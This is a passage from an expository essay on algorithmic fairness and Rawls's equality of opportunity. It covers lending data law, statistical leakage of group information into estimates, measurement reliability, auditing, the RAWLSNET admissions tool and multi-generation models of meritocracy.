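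According to Wang, Yin and colleagues, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. The EU's AI Act, however, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, widened the exception in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. The preamble calls bias correction "a substantial public interest", but allows the processing only exceptionally, where strictly necessary, and under the safeguards that already applied. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports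 that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in employment, education and credit.

A European bank therefore has a better legal basis than before for fitting a formal estimate, provided it can show that it needs data on race to do so. The fair-opportunity estimate is a harder case, because the bank would have to use each new applicant's race to set a price, and the preamble does not specify whether that counts as correcting bias. The rules may loosen further, since Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that on 21 October the member states agreed on a position, not yet law, that would weaken data protection more generally and free personal data for training AI.

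In the United States, the rules depend on the kind of loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B limit what lenders may ask about race and other protected traits, while the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires them to publish loan-level data on mortgages. Small-business lending is moving towards disclosure. Under section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, lenders must collect data on applications from small businesses, including whether women or minorities own them, and a revised CFPB rule requires compliance from 1 January 2028. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes these regulations.)

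The same agency has made it less legally risky for lenders to leave proxies uncorrected in blind models. Its rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule's effective date is 21 July 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that the courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act.

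The rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to groups that would otherwise struggle to get it. A fair-opportunity estimate based on race would face the more basic objection that it is disparate treatment.

Lenders probably record class origin, Rawls's main case, less than any other sensitive attribute. It is not among the protected categories that Wang, Yin and colleagues list for European data protection or American credit. It is also missing from Colorado's 2021 insurance law, which Zhang, Liu and Shi say covers race, national origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and gender identity. A bank may therefore face fewer legal obstacles to asking about class than about race, but it also has little reason to ask because it has no class discrimination claim to guard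 against.

Lenders probably cannot infer a missing family background from other data. The American census tabulates race by surname and by area, but a current address is weak evidence of the home in which someone grew up. Asking applicants is more promising, since the French household surveys that Lefranc and colleagues used recorded the father's occupation. But answers would be harder to trust if they affected the interest rate. Under a fair-opportunity estimate, an applicant would pay less by claiming a humbler background, and a bank could not easily check what the applicant's father did thirty years ago.

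## What the estimator must get right

A bank can have complete records and sound assumptions about opportunity and still get the wrong estimates when it fits a formula to the data. Modern fitting methods are designed for accurate prediction, and they allow errors in individual coefficients if the predictions improve. The formal estimate and the fair-opportunity estimate both depend on accurate coefficients.

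### How a penalty lets the group back in

With many features, ordinary regression starts to fit chance patterns in the data, so statisticians often add a penalty on large coefficients. *Ridge regression* minimises

average squared error + λ × (sum of squared coefficients).

A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero.

Suppose that the sensitive attribute s and a legitimate qualification x each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. The outcome depends on s alone, so the true coefficients are 1 for s and 0 for x. With λ = 0.5, the ridge coefficients solve

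1.5bₛ + 0.5bₓ = 1

0.5bₛ + 1.5bₓ = 0.5.

The solution is bₛ = 0.625 and bₓ = 0.125. The penalty has shrunk the coefficient on s, and the coefficient on x captures part of the lost effect because x is correlated with s. The bank then gives everyone the same value of s, as the formal estimate requires, but the 0.125 stays in the formula, so applicants still gain or lose from their group through x.

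Penalising x but not s fixes this. The first equation becomes bₛ + 0.5bₓ = 1, and the solution is bₛ = 1 and bₓ = 0. Omitting s would give x a weight of 0.5 without a penalty, or 0.33 with one, and all of that weight would be omitted-variable bias.

Exempting s from the penalty can cause the opposite error. If the outcome depends on x alone, with a true coefficient of 1, the exempted fit gives x a weight of 0.6 and s a weight of 0.2. The formal estimate discards the 0.2, although it comes from a real difference in merit. The fair-opportunity estimate avoids shifting weight from x to s without an exemption, as long as the bank residualises x before applying the penalty, because the residual is uncorrelated with s.

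Other methods leak in less visible ways. The *lasso*, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients, can set the coefficient on s to exactly zero, which gives the bank an attribute-blind model without its having chosen one. A random forest usually considers only a random subset of features at each split. If race is not in the subset, a tree can split on neighbourhood instead.

### Equal averages and unequal tails

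As the loan approvals showed, groups with equal average estimates can have unequal selection rates. The imbalance can grow as selection becomes stricter. Suppose estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 50 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 10 in one group and 15 in the other. An employer that hires everyone above 70 takes 2.3 per cent of the first group and 9.1 per cent of the second. If it raises the cutoff to 80, the second group's rate is about 17 times the first's.

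Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, proposed a transformation that makes the whole distribution the same. It replaces a qualification x with

w = G⁻¹(F(x | z)),

where z is the person's group. F(x | z) is the share of the group with a value of x or less, and G⁻¹ finds the value with the same share below it in a common distribution. The published version, Johndrow and Lum (2019), gives an example in which scores average 4 in one group and 5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A member of the higher group who scores 6 is above 84 per cent of the group. In a common distribution centred on 4.5, the score with 84 per cent below it is 5.5, so the 6 becomes 5.5.

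Residualising gives the same answer here, apart from a constant, because 6 is one point above its group's average and 5.5 is one point above 4.5. For bell-shaped scores, Lum and Johndrow (2016), in *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, used a formula that subtracts the group's predicted average and divides by the spread. The transformation does more than residualising only when the groups' distributions differ in spread or shape. Like Roemer's condition, it compares people by their rank within their own group.

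Ranks are a problem when many people tie, as they do on education in the loan data. Johndrow and Lum break ties by giving each borrower a random rank among the members of their group with the same education. The top 40 per cent of each group then count as highly educated, because 40 per cent of all borrowers are. Refitting the default model to this adjusted education gives a risk of 0.245 for high education and 0.395 for low. In any one draw, 40 per cent of each group get the lower figure, so the estimates are fully independent of the group, but whether some borrowers get a loan depends on the draw.

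To limit the role of luck, Johndrow and Lum average the predictions over 50 draws. In the loan data, averaging over many draws has an unwelcome effect:

| Education | Group | Chance of counting as highly educated | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | s− | 27% | 0.355 |
| Low | s+ | 0% | 0.395 |
| High | s− | 100% | 0.245 |
| High | s+ | 60% | 0.305 |

Both groups still average 0.335, but their distributions differ again. A bank that lends only to applicants scoring below 0.30 would approve 18 per cent of s− and nobody in s+. Averaging should do less damage with features that take many values, such as age.

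The estimator must also adjust the qualifications jointly, because groups can match on each qualification and still differ in how the qualifications combine. Suppose half of each group has a good test score and half has a good interview. In one group the same people do well at both, while in the other nobody does well at both. Each qualification is independent of group, but an employer who requires both will hire only from the first group. Johndrow and Lum therefore adjust the qualifications in sequence, ranking people on each one against members of their group who have the same adjusted values on the earlier ones. In their simulation, separate adjustments left one group with a much longer upper tail of predictions, while sequential adjustment made the two groups' distributions nearly identical.

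Their main test used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, collected by the news organisation ProPublica. They predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years, using age, sex and four counts of earlier charges. They wanted predictions independent of race because black and white Americans use drugs at roughly the same rate, but police arrest black users several times as often, which makes re-arrest a biased label. A random forest that did not use race ranked the re-arrested defendant higher in 72 per cent of pairs where only one defendant was re-arrested, and in 71 per cent after the adjustment.

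| Measure | Adjusted? | African American | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly predicted to be re-arrested, among those who were not | No | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| | Yes | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Predictions of re-arrest that were correct | No | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| | Yes | 75% | 63% | 65% |

The adjustment narrowed the differences between racial groups in the rate of wrongful predictions, and the group with the highest rate changed from African American to white defendants. It also widened the differences in how often a prediction of re-arrest was correct. Ranking accuracy fell by one percentage point, but the small loss offers limited reassurance because Johndrow and Lum measured it using re-arrest, a label they distrust.

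Newer methods let the user choose how much information about the group to remove. In *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) look for combinations of features that predict the outcome, the sensitive attribute or both. They start without the shared combinations and add them back one at a time. Each addition can lower the best achievable error but never raise it, and may restore dependence on the group. They measure that dependence by *distance covariance*, which, unlike ordinary covariance, is zero only if the estimate and the group are independent. Deleting a combination removes all information about the group only if the remaining features are unrelated to the group.

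### Equal talent measured with unequal noise

Even identical distributions do not give equally talented people equal chances if a test measures one group less accurately. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, defines a score's *reliability* as the share of its variance that comes from true quality. The rest is chance. A high score is partly good luck, so the most accurate estimate of talent shrinks the score towards the average:

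estimate = group average + reliability × (score − group average).

Suppose that talent has the same distribution in two groups. The test has a reliability of 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, perhaps because the second group takes it in a foreign language. A score 10 points above average then becomes an estimate 8 points above average in the first group and 5 in the second. Two people with the same score get different estimates, although neither group is more talented. Below the average, the lower reliability helps people in the second group, because a score 10 points below average becomes an estimate only 5 points below, compared with 8 in the first group.

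When the cutoff is high, ignoring reliability reverses which group has the advantage. If a university admits everyone who scores at least 20 points above average, it takes 3.7 per cent of the first group and 7.9 per cent of the second, because the second group's noisier scores land far above average more often. If it instead requires a shrunken estimate at least 15 points above average, it takes 4.7 per cent of the first group and 1.7 per cent of the second.

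A regression with one coefficient for everybody gives both groups the same credit for the same score. If the groups are equally large, the coefficient is 0.62, so someone who scores 10 points above average is estimated to be 6.2 points above average. This is less accurate than using each group's own reliability, but a follower of Rawls has good reason to prefer it because equally talented people get the same estimate on average.

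No formula removes the noise in test scores. If the university admits the top tenth of each group, admission rates are equal across groups, but an applicant whose talent is 20 points above average gets in 87 per cent of the time if the test is reliable and 57 per cent of the time if it is not. Better measurement would help more than another correction. Averaging the scores from four sittings raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, if luck on one day is unrelated to luck on the next.

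### The reverse regression dispute

The same problem divided experts on pay discrimination in the early 1980s. The usual method, *direct regression*, predicts pay from qualifications and sex, and tests whether women earn less than men with the same qualifications. *Reverse regression* predicts qualifications from pay and sex, and tests whether women are better qualified than men with the same pay. The two methods often gave conflicting results, even though the two tests sound equivalent. Direct regression would show discrimination against women where reverse regression showed none, or even showed discrimination against men.

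The economist Arthur Goldberger analysed the dispute in *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (1984). He showed that the right method depends on how pay, productivity and recorded qualifications are related, and that reverse regression is correct only under restrictive assumptions.

A firm that does not discriminate can produce every version of the conflict. Suppose men's productivity is 10 points higher on average because they have had longer careers, and the firm rewards productivity equally in both sexes. Each noisy quantity in the table has a reliability of 0.5 within each sex.

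| What is noisy | Men's extra pay at equal qualifications | Men's extra qualifications at equal pay |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded qualifications | 5 | 0 |
| Pay | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, a man and a woman with the same record differ in expected productivity, because the best estimate for each lies halfway between the record and the average for their sex. Direct regression therefore falsely indicates discrimination. In the second row, reverse regression produces the corresponding error about pay and falsely indicates that the firm favours women. With noise in both the record and pay, women earn less than men with the same record and have weaker records than men with the same pay.

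A lender's formal estimate has the fault in the first row. If a legitimate qualification has a reliability of 0.5, the group coefficient absorbs half of the real difference in merit, and the formal estimate discards that half. The fair-opportunity estimate discards average differences anyway, so this error does not affect its comparison of group averages.

### When qualifications nearly reveal the group

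To separate the contribution of a qualification from that of the group, a bank needs data on members of both groups at the same level of the qualification. Statisticians call this *overlap*. If everyone in s− lives in one district and everyone in s+ lives in another, no regression can separate the district's association with defaults from the group's.

Near-separation is more common and harder to notice. In a linear regression with one qualification, a correlation of ρ between s and x multiplies the standard error of x's coefficient by 1/√(1 − ρ²), if the unexplained variation stays the same. The factor is 1.15 at a correlation of 0.5, but 3.2 at 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99. Leakage also grows, and in the ridge example the unwanted weight on x rises from 0.125 at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.35 at 0.95.

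A flexible model can hide a lack of data about one group. The discrimination-free price requires a prediction for each customer as a member of every group. If a neighbourhood has 998 residents from one group and 2 from the other, the model will still produce both predictions, but the one for the smaller group will be based on two people or on patterns in other neighbourhoods.

More detailed records can make the problem worse. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas, 2026) faces the same difficulty in comparing the incomes of people from different backgrounds at the same ages. Describing backgrounds in more detail captures more unequal opportunity, but it leaves many types of people with nobody observed at some ages. The paper's correction gives extra weight to people from rare combinations of background and age, and these weights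 can become extreme. If a type makes up 2 per cent of a sample but should count for 20 per cent, it gets a weight of 10, so an unusual income in that type changes the result ten times as much as it would without weighting. The paper limits the weights by smoothing the estimated age distributions, so the result relies on an assumption about the people missing from the sample.

Residualising needs less overlap to produce an answer, but the answer may be uninformative. If group membership exactly determines a qualification, everyone's residual is zero and nobody gets credit for it.

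### Measuring how far circumstances explain outcomes

Residualising also depends on how well the first model predicts a qualification from people's circumstances. If the model underfits, some of the effect of circumstances stays in the residual and is counted as merit. A model that overfits also captures individual peculiarities, so residualising removes some of people's merit along with the effect of their circumstances.

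Economists have studied both errors while measuring inequality of opportunity. A common method predicts each person's income from circumstances such as parental education, then calculates the Gini coefficient of the predictions. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to nearly 1, when one person has all the income. Dividing the Gini of the predictions by the Gini of actual incomes gives the share of inequality associated with circumstances. *Debiased Machine Learning U-Statistics* (Escanciano and Terschuur, 2026) shows that this *plug-in* estimate is biased when a machine-learning model supplies the predictions.

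Suppose that two types of people earn £15,000 and £25,000 on average, but a cautious model predicts £19,000 and £21,000. The plug-in method gives a difference of £2,000 instead of £10,000. The *debiased* method uses the predictions only to decide which member of each pair should have the higher income. It then counts the actual difference in income as positive if the predicted order was right and negative if it was wrong. Over many pairs the average comes to £10,000, because the model ranks the two types correctly despite its errors in the amounts.

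The method also makes each prediction with a model fitted to other people, so that nobody's own income can influence their prediction. The usual way of splitting a sample loses information here because it counts only pairs within the same group. With six people in two groups of three, 9 of the 15 possible pairs go unused. Escanciano and Terschuur divide the pairs rather than the people, so that each pair counts once.

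They applied both methods to 29 European countries, using a 2019 survey of people aged 25 to 59. The predictions came from conditional inference forests, a kind of random forest popular in this literature. These are some of their estimates of the share of income inequality that goes with circumstances:

| Country | Plug-in | Debiased | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5% | 7% | 1–13% |
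| Germany | 16% | 21% | 17–26% |
| Norway | 15% | 24% | 17–31% |
| Spain | 38% | 42% | 40–45% |
| Romania | 47% | 56% | 53–59% |
| Bulgaria | 49% | 60% | 57–63% |

The plug-in estimate was too low in every country because the forests' smoothing lowered it more than their overfitting raised it. With other learners, it could be too high. Plug-in estimates for the same country sometimes differed by almost 40 percentage points between learners, while the debiased estimates stayed close together. That stability is good evidence for the correction, since the inequality in a country does not depend on the learner used to estimate it.

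Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas found a bias in the opposite direction using a 2023 survey of 22,491 people in Spain. They first corrected incomes for age, since a 25-year-old's income is a poor guide to lifetime earnings. When they treated the corrected incomes as recorded data, circumstances explained 9.2 to 9.9 per cent of the variance of log income. Accounting for errors in the age correction reduced this to 8.4 to 8.6 per cent. The reduction was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level with only one of the three learners they tried.

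The gap between the two Spanish figures, 42 per cent and about 8.5 per cent, overstates the difference between the findings. Variance squares differences, so if predicted incomes are spread 30 per cent as widely as actual incomes, they explain only 9 per cent of the variance. The studies also used different years, samples and lists of circumstances.

Both figures include inherited talent along with the other advantages of family background, so neither measures violations of Rawls's principle. They also omit circumstances that the surveys did not record.

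Debiasing corrects a summary such as a national share or an average gap. It adds the average effect of the model's errors back into that summary but leaves each person's prediction unchanged. A bank can therefore use it to find out how strongly circumstances affect its applicants on average, but the estimate that sets an applicant's interest rate may still be too conservative.

### What an auditor can test

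An auditor with access to the fitting code can test for leakage by replacing the outcomes with the sensitive attribute and refitting the model. In a linear model, every qualification should then get a weight of about zero. The ridge regression above would fail, with a weight of 0.125 on x, and the version that exempts s would pass. The auditor can also count the members of each group at each level of a qualification to see where the estimates lack overlap.

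Johndrow and Lum tested whether their adjusted data were independent of race by checking that the ranks were spread evenly within each race and that no single feature was still associated with race. They acknowledge that combinations of features their models had missed could still be associated with race. An auditor can go further and train a model to predict race from all the adjusted features together. If the model does better than chance on new records, the adjustment has failed. Failing to beat chance doesn't prove independence, because a better model might still succeed.

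Repeating a test on the same people estimates its reliability but detects only errors that change between sittings. Arbuzov separates this kind of noise from lasting bias, which an evaluator adds every time. A test that always scores one group five points too low can still give perfectly consistent results.

Auditors who use a model's predictions in place of missing outcomes can underestimate an attribute's effect. Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas simulated a yes-or-no attribute that raised the outcome by exactly 1. An analysis of predicted outcomes put the effect at about 0.72 with 500 records and 0.90 with 5,000, because the learner had shrunk it toward zero. Their corrected estimate was close to 1 in both cases.

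Real outcomes can mislead an auditor too. A standard test for prejudice asks whether people from one group perform better than others who only just got in, which suggests that they had to clear a higher bar. Suppose that managers add 5 points to the scores of one group and take 5 from the other, and that the scores have a reliability of 0.5. Arbuzov's formula for the difference in true quality at the bar is

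gap = reliability × (difference in treatment) + (1 − reliability) × (difference in group averages),

with both differences measured so that a positive gap means the disfavoured group's members are better. If the groups are equally able on average, the gap is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, and the auditor detects the prejudice. If the disfavoured group's average is 10 points lower, perhaps because of worse schools, the gap is 5 − 5 = 0. The managers are just as prejudiced, but the people at the bar perform equally well. The auditor cannot distinguish this firm from a fair one without knowing the average ability of all the applicants, and the performance records cover only the people the firm hired.

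## Correcting the estimate or correcting the opportunities

The most basic objection to estimating merit as a way of applying Rawls's principle is that even an estimator free of all these errors would be applied only to people who have finished school. The principle concerns the upbringing, schooling and training they received before then, and adjusting a test score changes none of these.

*Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) argues that Rawls's principles regulate institutions over time, and that it is unclear how to apply them to a single decision. Following the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, the paper distinguishes fairness at the moment of decision from fairness in developmental opportunities, such as schooling, and from fairness over a lifetime. It rejects Heidari and colleagues' derivations of equality of odds and statistical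 parity from Rawls's principle because those derivations cover only the moment of decision.

### The conflict with formal equality of opportunity

Hiring on an adjusted score can also violate formal equality of opportunity. On the earlier test, where bad schooling lowers scores by 20 points, the advantaged group averages 80 and the disadvantaged group 60. Suppose an employer must choose between an advantaged applicant who scores 85 and a disadvantaged one who scores 70. Under formal equality of opportunity, the applicant with the higher score should get the job. But the fair-opportunity estimate ranks the disadvantaged applicant higher, because 70 is 10 points above that group's average and 85 is only 5 points above the advantaged group's.

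If the score measures how well someone can do the job now, the employer who follows the estimate gets a weaker worker. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. Banks likewise need borrowers who will repay.

They also doubt that anyone can separate effort from circumstances. A child born into a circus family might have a gift for acrobatics and practise hard, which leads the family to coach more and the child to practise more. No subtraction can then separate the child's contribution to the resulting skill from the family's. They see no injustice in this case anyway, because a circus upbringing helps in only one career. Unfairness begins when a person's background helps or hinders them in nearly every field, as class often does.

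Adjusting scores does violate formal equality of opportunity whenever the scores measure real skill. But the charge that it does nothing for fair equality of opportunity is slightly overstated. If every employer used an accurate estimate of talent and ambition, equally gifted and ambitious applicants would have equal chances of being hired, which is part of what Rawls asked for. They would still have unequal skills, though, and some would struggle in jobs that others had trained for. The correction would also miss anyone who had left school early and never applied.

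Arif Khan and colleagues suggest a compromise for hiring. A law firm that needs paralegals could shortlist everyone with the required certificate, choose among them by lottery, and train the people it hires. The firm wouldn't have to estimate anyone's talent, but this approach ignores differences in skill among certified applicants and offers nothing to people who could not afford the certificate.

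### When the decision is itself an opportunity

The objection is weaker for universities, because a university place is one of the opportunities that Rawls's principle covers. The applicant who scored 70 has more talent and ambition than the one who scored 85 (4 units against 3.5), and might overtake the higher scorer after three years of equally good teaching. An admissions office that disregards the present gap in scores is choosing whom to train. Arif Khan and colleagues add that students pay part of the cost of their training, which makes it easier for a university than for an employer to choose on potential.

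In their 2022 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues use university admissions to distinguish Rawls from Roemer. In their example, two applicants from different groups have the same rank within their groups. A follower of Roemer would admit both and do nothing more. A follower of Rawls would also give the disadvantaged student tutoring and a scholarship, since otherwise that student would have to work harder to do equally well. This fits Rawls's concern with people's prospects, and adjusting a score can't provide tutoring. But the university still has to identify equally talented applicants, and ranking them within groups requires the same assumptions about talent as before.

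### How RAWLSNET sets an admissions policy

Liu and colleagues turned the idea of intervening earlier into a computer program, RAWLSNET. It uses a *Bayesian network*, which is a graph with a table at each variable giving the probability of each value, depending on the variables that point to it. The user sorts the variables into three kinds: justifying (talent and ambition), sensitive (such as class) and other (such as test scores). The user also names a good position, such as a job, and one earlier decision that somebody can change, such as college admission. RAWLSNET then looks for admission probabilities that satisfy

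P(job | talent, s) = P(job | talent).

Only the college's earlier decision may change. It alters who becomes qualified, while employers continue to hire as before. Liu and colleagues intend this to promote fair equality of opportunity without new violations of formal equality of opportunity.

In their main example, applicants are rich or poor and have high or low talent. The network contains these probabilities:

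| | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| High test score, if talent is low | 10% | 25% |
| High test score, if talent is high | 90% | 95% |
| Good job without college | 10% | 25% |
| Good job with college | 90% | 95% |

The college admits 10 per cent of rich applicants with low scores and 85 per cent of those with high scores. If it admitted poor applicants at the same rates, a talented poor applicant would have a 72 per cent chance of a good job, compared with 82 per cent for a talented rich one. For applicants with low talent, the chances would be 24 per cent for the poor and 45 per cent for the rich.

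Let a and b be the admission probabilities for poor applicants with low and high scores. A talented poor applicant gets into college with probability 0.1a + 0.9b, and college raises the chance of a good job from 0.1 to 0.9. The two equations are therefore

0.1 + 0.8(0.1a + 0.9b) = 0.819

0.1 + 0.8(0.9a + 0.1b) = 0.451,

where the right-hand sides are the chances of rich applicants with high and low talent. The solution is a = 0.38 and b = 0.96. The college must admit 38 per cent of poor applicants with low scores and 96 per cent of those with high scores.

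The equations are linear because each person goes through admissions once, so every route to a job includes exactly one admission probability, multiplied by known numbers. Liu and colleagues also require that no other variable in the network influence talent or class. If going to college could change a person's class, the chance of a job within each class would be a fraction with the unknown probabilities in its denominator, and the equations would no longer be linear.

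In the example, 80 per cent of applicants are poor and half of each class are talented, so this policy would admit about 64 per cent overall. If the college has room for only half of the applicants, no policy satisfies the condition exactly. RAWLSNET then finds the admission probabilities that come closest by minimising the squared differences between the two sides of the equations.

Whether the policy satisfies formal equality of opportunity depends on what that principle covers. Liu and colleagues apply it only to jobs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to "positions and posts that confer superior advantages", which could easily include a place at a prestigious college. On that reading, a college violates the principle if it admits 38 per cent of poor applicants with low scores and 10 per cent of rich applicants with the same scores.

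The employers in the example may violate it too, because they hire rich graduates more often than poor ones. If this is favouritism, the admissions policy compensates for it but does not stop it.

The model also assumes that graduates find good jobs at the same rate however many of them there are. The share of people with good jobs is 51 per cent if the college treats rich and poor alike and 63 per cent under the new policy. Rawls expected training to earn a smaller premium once more people had it. A modeller could fix the total number of jobs, but equal prospects might then be impossible.

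### Elections, salaries and promotions

Liu and colleagues also tried RAWLSNET on an invented example about elections and on records of students in India. In the election example, leadership skill justifies unequal chances, a political family is the sensitive attribute, and campaign funding is the decision that can change. In the student records, the earliest available school test score stands in for talent, sex is the sensitive attribute, and the outcome is a good salary, defined as one above the median. RAWLSNET changes who gets a competitive internship.

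| Chance of success | Advantaged, before | Disadvantaged, before | Advantaged, after | Disadvantaged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election, good leaders | 74.1% | 42.3% | 68.2% | 62.6% |
| Election, poor leaders | 72.3% | 37.6% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Good salary, high scorers | 61.87% | 33.89% | 47.76% | 47.76% |
| Good salary, low scorers | 50.86% | 30.59% | 43.06% | 43.06% |

The elections have no exact solution, because seven of the eight funding probabilities would have to exceed 1. The closest valid policy narrows the gap for good leaders from 32 points to 6. But candidates from ordinary families gain over 20 points, while those from political families lose about 6. Unless over three quarters of the candidates come from political families, more people win than before, even though a real election has a fixed number of seats.

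RAWLSNET exactly satisfies the condition for the students. Before the change, even women with high scores were less likely to earn a good salary than men with low scores.

A third case uses artificial staff records from IBM. Education stands in for talent, and work-life balance is the factor an employer can change. RAWLSNET makes men's and women's promotion rates equal at every level of education, but at four of the five levels the new rate is lower than either sex had before. Among staff with doctorates it is 34.8 per cent, down from 40.2 for men and 36.5 for women. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to equality of opportunity. When people compete for a fixed number of places, one person's loss is at least another's gain, but here only staff with bachelor's degrees benefit.

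### Test scores in place of talent

These results describe fair equality of opportunity only if school scores and education measure talent, but Liu and colleagues concede that home life affects even early test scores.

In the college example, suppose the modeller has no record of talent and equalises job prospects among people with the same test score. The college then has to admit 27.5 per cent of poor applicants with low scores and 93 per cent of those with high scores. This policy succeeds completely by the modeller's measure, but talented people still have a 79 per cent chance of a good job if they are poor and 82 per cent if they are rich. For people with low talent, the chances are 37 and 45 per cent. The gap remains because a high score is weaker evidence of talent in a rich applicant, so the policy equalises prospects between rich and poor people who are not equally likely to be talented.

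Liu and colleagues therefore advise against following RAWLSNET's recommendations directly unless the user has a reliable and unbiased measure of talent. They recommend testing a policy on several networks, each with a different assumed distribution of talent. A policy that works in all of them has some support, while one that fails badly in a few needs more research.

A better use for the program may be to generate artificial records of a society that satisfies Rawls's principle. Liu and colleagues call these records *aspirational data*. If a learning algorithm trained on them still produces unfair predictions, biased data cannot be the only cause. The records would also include each imaginary person's talent, so researchers could check whether an adjusted qualification measures that talent, at least under the network's assumptions.

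### Fair decisions repeated over generations

RAWLSNET models one admission and one job for each person, but in real life the result of one competition affects the next. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a bank that gives women smaller portfolios and slower promotions than men. When a senior post opens, the men really are better qualified, and the bank can choose one of them without discriminating at that stage. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

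In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) ask whether groups can diverge even if every decision is fair. In their model, two equally large groups compete for college in each generation. Everyone is either a high or a low type, and the college has places for a fraction α of the population. It admits high types first and gives any remaining places to low types, at equal rates in both groups. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this is the only rule without lotteries that fills every place, always prefers high types and satisfies equality of odds.

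People who attend college become or remain high types with probability p. High types who don't attend remain high with a much lower probability q, and low types who don't attend stay low. The next generation starts with the types this one ended with.

On average, both groups end up with the same share of high types, αp. With α = 0.3 and p = 0.9, that is 27 per cent. But the groups can take a long time to get there. When the college has room for all the high types, the expected change is

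next gap = p × (2 − 2α)/(2 − X) × present gap,

where X is the sum of the two groups' shares of high types and settles at 2αp. With these numbers, each generation inherits 86 per cent of the previous gap, so halving it takes nearly five generations. If college worked even better, with p = 0.99, halving the gap would take about 48. A more effective college makes everyone's success depend more on admission, and admission depends on what people inherit.

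Chance can also create new gaps between identical groups, especially small ones. In simulations where the college had room for one person in ten, gaps between groups of about 100 people reached about half the maximum possible size within 100 generations. These gaps eventually closed, but others opened.

The result changes if the leading group gets even a slight extra advantage, for example because its members help one another find work. Pokharel and colleagues represent this by giving people in the leading group who miss college an extra chance ε of being high types. Any positive ε produces a permanent gap. With q set to zero, the other group loses all its college places in the long run once ε reaches

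2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α).

For p = 0.9, this threshold is 15 per cent if the college can admit three people in ten, but only 2.5 per cent if it can admit one in ten. In a more realistic simulation, where ability varied continuously, an average boost of 0.06 standard deviations gave the leading group about 60 per cent of the places.

The model is Williams's warrior society over many generations. Each competition is formally fair, yet a child's prospects depend on the parents' success. The model also supports the view that admissions can repair unequal opportunity. Suppose 40 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other are high types, with α = 0.3, p = 0.9 and q = 0.4. Under the meritocratic rule, the expected gap falls from 30 points to 25 in the next generation. If the college instead gave each group half the places, the gap would fall to 4 points. The overall share of high types would also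 be slightly larger, 29 per cent instead of 27, because a place helps a low type more than a high type. This assumes that college is equally likely to succeed with both types, which is optimistic about students who arrive badly prepared.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, study repeated loans, which can raise or lower a borrower's credit score. Their long-term standard requires both groups to gain equally in qualifications on average. They divide any difference in gains into the immediate effect of the loans, the delayed effect of moving people into better or worse positions, and the difference that would have arisen if the bank had lent to nobody.

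They compare this standard with *benefit fairness*, which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. The two can conflict. Suppose a loan is worth 10 points to half of one group and to a fifth of the other, and nothing to anyone else. A bank that lends to everyone who would benefit satisfies benefit fairness, but the first group gains 5 points on average and the second gains 2. Lear and Zhang show that benefit fairness removes the difference in immediate effects if both groups have the same mix of potential gains over time.

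In lending simulations, Lear and Zhang's method produced smaller differences in gains than three alternatives, as expected, since only their method aimed to reduce those differences. Training reduced the immediate effects more than the delayed ones, which are closer to Rawls's concern with life prospects. Equal gains would also preserve any initial gap, so Lear and Zhang offer a second version that counts it. Both versions compare group averages, whereas Rawls compares people with the same talent and ambition.

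### Should talent count, and how much?

All these attempts to repair opportunities accept that talent may affect a person's prospects. Richard Arneson, one of the principle's main critics, objects that talent is as unearned as class. In *Rawls Responsibility and Distributive Justice*, he lists talent alongside inherited wealth and early socialisation as prizes in "natural lotteries". If it is unfair for a child to become a surgeon because of inherited wealth, it seems equally unfair for a child to become one because of inherited talent.

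The same dispute occurs over schooling. In *Luck, Choice and Educational Equality*, Calvert discusses two ideals described by Harry Brighouse. Under the meritocratic ideal, which owes much to Rawls, class should not determine how well children do at school, and under the radical ideal, natural talent should not determine it either. Calvert thinks Brighouse's reasoning points towards the radical ideal, although Brighouse prefers the meritocratic one. A statistician who adopted the radical ideal would have to remove talent as well as class from an estimate of merit, leaving at most ambition, and such an estimate would be of little use to a hospital choosing surgeons.

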